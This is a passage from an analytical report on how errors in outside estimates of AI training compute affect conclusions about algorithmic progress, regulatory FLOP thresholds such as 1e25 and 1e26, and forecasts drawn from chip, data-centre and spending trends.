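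The comparison with GPT-4 is much more sensitive to errors in the GPT-4 estimate. If GPT-4 took only 7e24 FLOP, a run of 2e29 would be about 29,000 times larger instead of 10,000. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would also have been only a third as big as Epoch AI thought. Repeating that smaller jump from the smaller starting point would take about 2.2e28 FLOP, one-ninth of 2e29. If training compute grows 4 times a year, the industry would reach that level 19 months sooner than 2e29. The 2e29 figure depends mostly on chip and power supply, but describing it as "another jump like GPT-2 to GPT-4" relies on the leak.

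### Algorithmic progress looks too small if compute looks too large

Models improve because developers use more compute and because they use it better. Researchers can't observe the second part directly, so they estimate it from whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training compute:

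*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained in a consistent way, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

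Suppose the newest models in such a study took a third of the compute that the database lists, and the figures for models from two years earlier are correct. The true rate would then be 6 × √3, or about 10 times a year. If all the figures are too high by the same factor, the rate doesn't change. Models with imputed compute can't be used as evidence that algorithms have improved, because imputation assumes that they used compute about as well as the comparison models.

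Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate attributes only 54% of the gains to better algorithms. They found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with 0.297 coming from better algorithms. The rest corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend.

Anthropic's figures would shift that balance considerably. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 3.6e25 FLOP. If a leading Claude model two years later took just under 1e26 FLOP, Anthropic's training compute grew only 1.7-fold a year. With capability still rising by 0.55 units, algorithms would account for about 84% of the gain, and the compute needed for a given capability would be falling 16-fold each year. The calculation is rough because the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure is imputed and capability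 may have risen at a different speed in 2026. But it shows that Kaplan's claim is consistent with the lower compute totals.

The result would not contradict Ho and colleagues, whose full range runs from no progress to a 50-fold gain each year. Most of that uncertainty comes from *k*, which was much lower for Llama 3.1 than for the two older families. Better compute figures for closed models would help, but they wouldn't resolve the uncertainty in *k*.

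Some apparent algorithmic progress may really be compute that nobody counted. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and post-training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. It also points out that a small model can learn from a larger one, a technique called distillation, while most counts leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis for this reason, but they could exclude only the ones they knew about.

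### Which side of a legal threshold

A small error can change which side of a regulatory threshold a nearby model falls on. Epoch AI places 33 models at or above 1e25 FLOP, and it thinks another 22 are below that level but can't confidently rule them out. If all 22 are above it, the total is 55. The count of 33 could also be too high. Eight of the models that Epoch AI rates as low-precision, from Aramco's Metabrain to GPT-4 Turbo, have estimates below 3e25, so a threefold overestimate would put each of them under 1e25.

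The list is even less reliable at 1e26. Epoch AI gives only two models a figure above that, Grok-3 at 4.6e26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that Opus 4 may have been below 1e26. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, but the hardware evidence suggests about 2e26. So two of the three candidates for the higher category may be misclassified.

Errors in compute estimates change the forecast counts proportionally less as the frontier moves further above the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. If all its compute figures were three times too high, the industry would be nine months behind that schedule, with about 14 models at the start of 2027 instead of 30. For the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning's ranges for the number of models above each of the two thresholds differ only by a factor of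 about 2.2, even though one threshold is ten times the other. A threefold error in compute would then change the count by a factor of about 1.5.

Epoch AI also gave a conservative projection of 10 models for the start of 2027 and an aggressive one of 80. That date is weeks away, but the projections will be hard to score because outsiders will have to estimate which models qualify.

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run avoids some of these problems. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and found that it would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the same models would qualify. But an error in the estimate for the largest run would change the threshold for every model, and the developer of the largest model usually hasn't published its compute.

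Anthropic proposes a simpler change, lowering the fixed threshold for large developers from 1e26 to 1e25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish argues a 1e26 threshold alone could miss some very capable models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to account for what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

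The lower threshold would make it much easier to classify the biggest models. Astra's estimate is 94 times 1e25, so even a large error would leave it above the threshold. The doubtful cases would be smaller models, including many of Epoch AI's 22. A developer's legal duties don't depend on these outside estimates, since it knows how much compute it used. The estimates matter to legislators deciding where to set the threshold, and to anyone trying to identify a developer that failed to report a model.

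Even a developer with complete records has to know which compute counts under the law. According to Epoch AI, the EU's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Generating such data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining budget. A model that Epoch AI lists at 9e24 FLOP would be over the EU's threshold if its synthetic data took a similar share.

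### Forecasts from chips, data centres and spending

Some forecasts start from hardware or money instead of estimates of individual models. Josh You tracks the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* follows the record for computing capacity at a single data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers a company's budget.

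| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times |
| Record capacity of a single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| Compute of the largest training runs, long-term trend | 4 to 5 times |

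Training compute has grown faster than supercomputers have, mainly because training runs have become longer. If supercomputers grow 2.5 times a year and training time grows 1.53 times, training compute grows 3.8 times. Including the rise in utilization that Epoch AI found, about 1.1 times a year, brings this to 4.2 times, almost exactly the fitted trend.

That agreement is good evidence for the historical growth rate, but it is not fully independent, because Pilz and colleagues took some of the machines in their dataset from Epoch AI's database of models. They estimate that their data covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

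The growth in training time is also a reason to doubt that the trend can continue unchanged. At 1.53 times a year, training runs would grow from 95 days to more than a year in a little over three years. Epoch AI considers runs that long unlikely, since a developer would do better to start later with improved methods. Starting from the estimate for Astra, the largest run in September 2030 would use about 3.7e28 FLOP if training time stops growing and hardware continues to grow 2.5 times a year. If total training compute instead grows 4.5 times a year, the largest run would use 3.9e29 FLOP. The difference between these projections is larger than any likely error in the Astra estimate.

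Hardware forecasts are most useful for setting an upper limit on training compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027, with the two or three largest companies each using 15 to 20% of them. A company with 15 million could do about 4.5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, if it used them all for training and none for serving users or running experiments.

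No company uses all its computing power for one training run. If Astra trained on 100,000 GB200s, it used about 15% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet had grown by the time of the run, so the share would have been smaller. Epoch AI expects the fleet to grow about fourfold in 2026, and reports that Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Neither figure shows whether OpenAI will use the new chips for a larger training run, more experiments or more users.

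Spending on compute can grow much faster than training runs, as it did at Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took 1.6e25 FLOP. If Anthropic's training runs had grown as fast as its spending, its models would have reached about 4e26 FLOP by mid-2026, even without any improvement in chips. Most of its 2026 models took less than a quarter of that.

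Outsiders need to know how a company divided its compute to estimate the size of a training run from its budget. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company has started to report. Without knowing the share that went to a particular run, outsiders can use the budget only to set a very loose upper limit. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, $10 billion would buy about 6e27 FLOP, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models each used less than a sixtieth of that.
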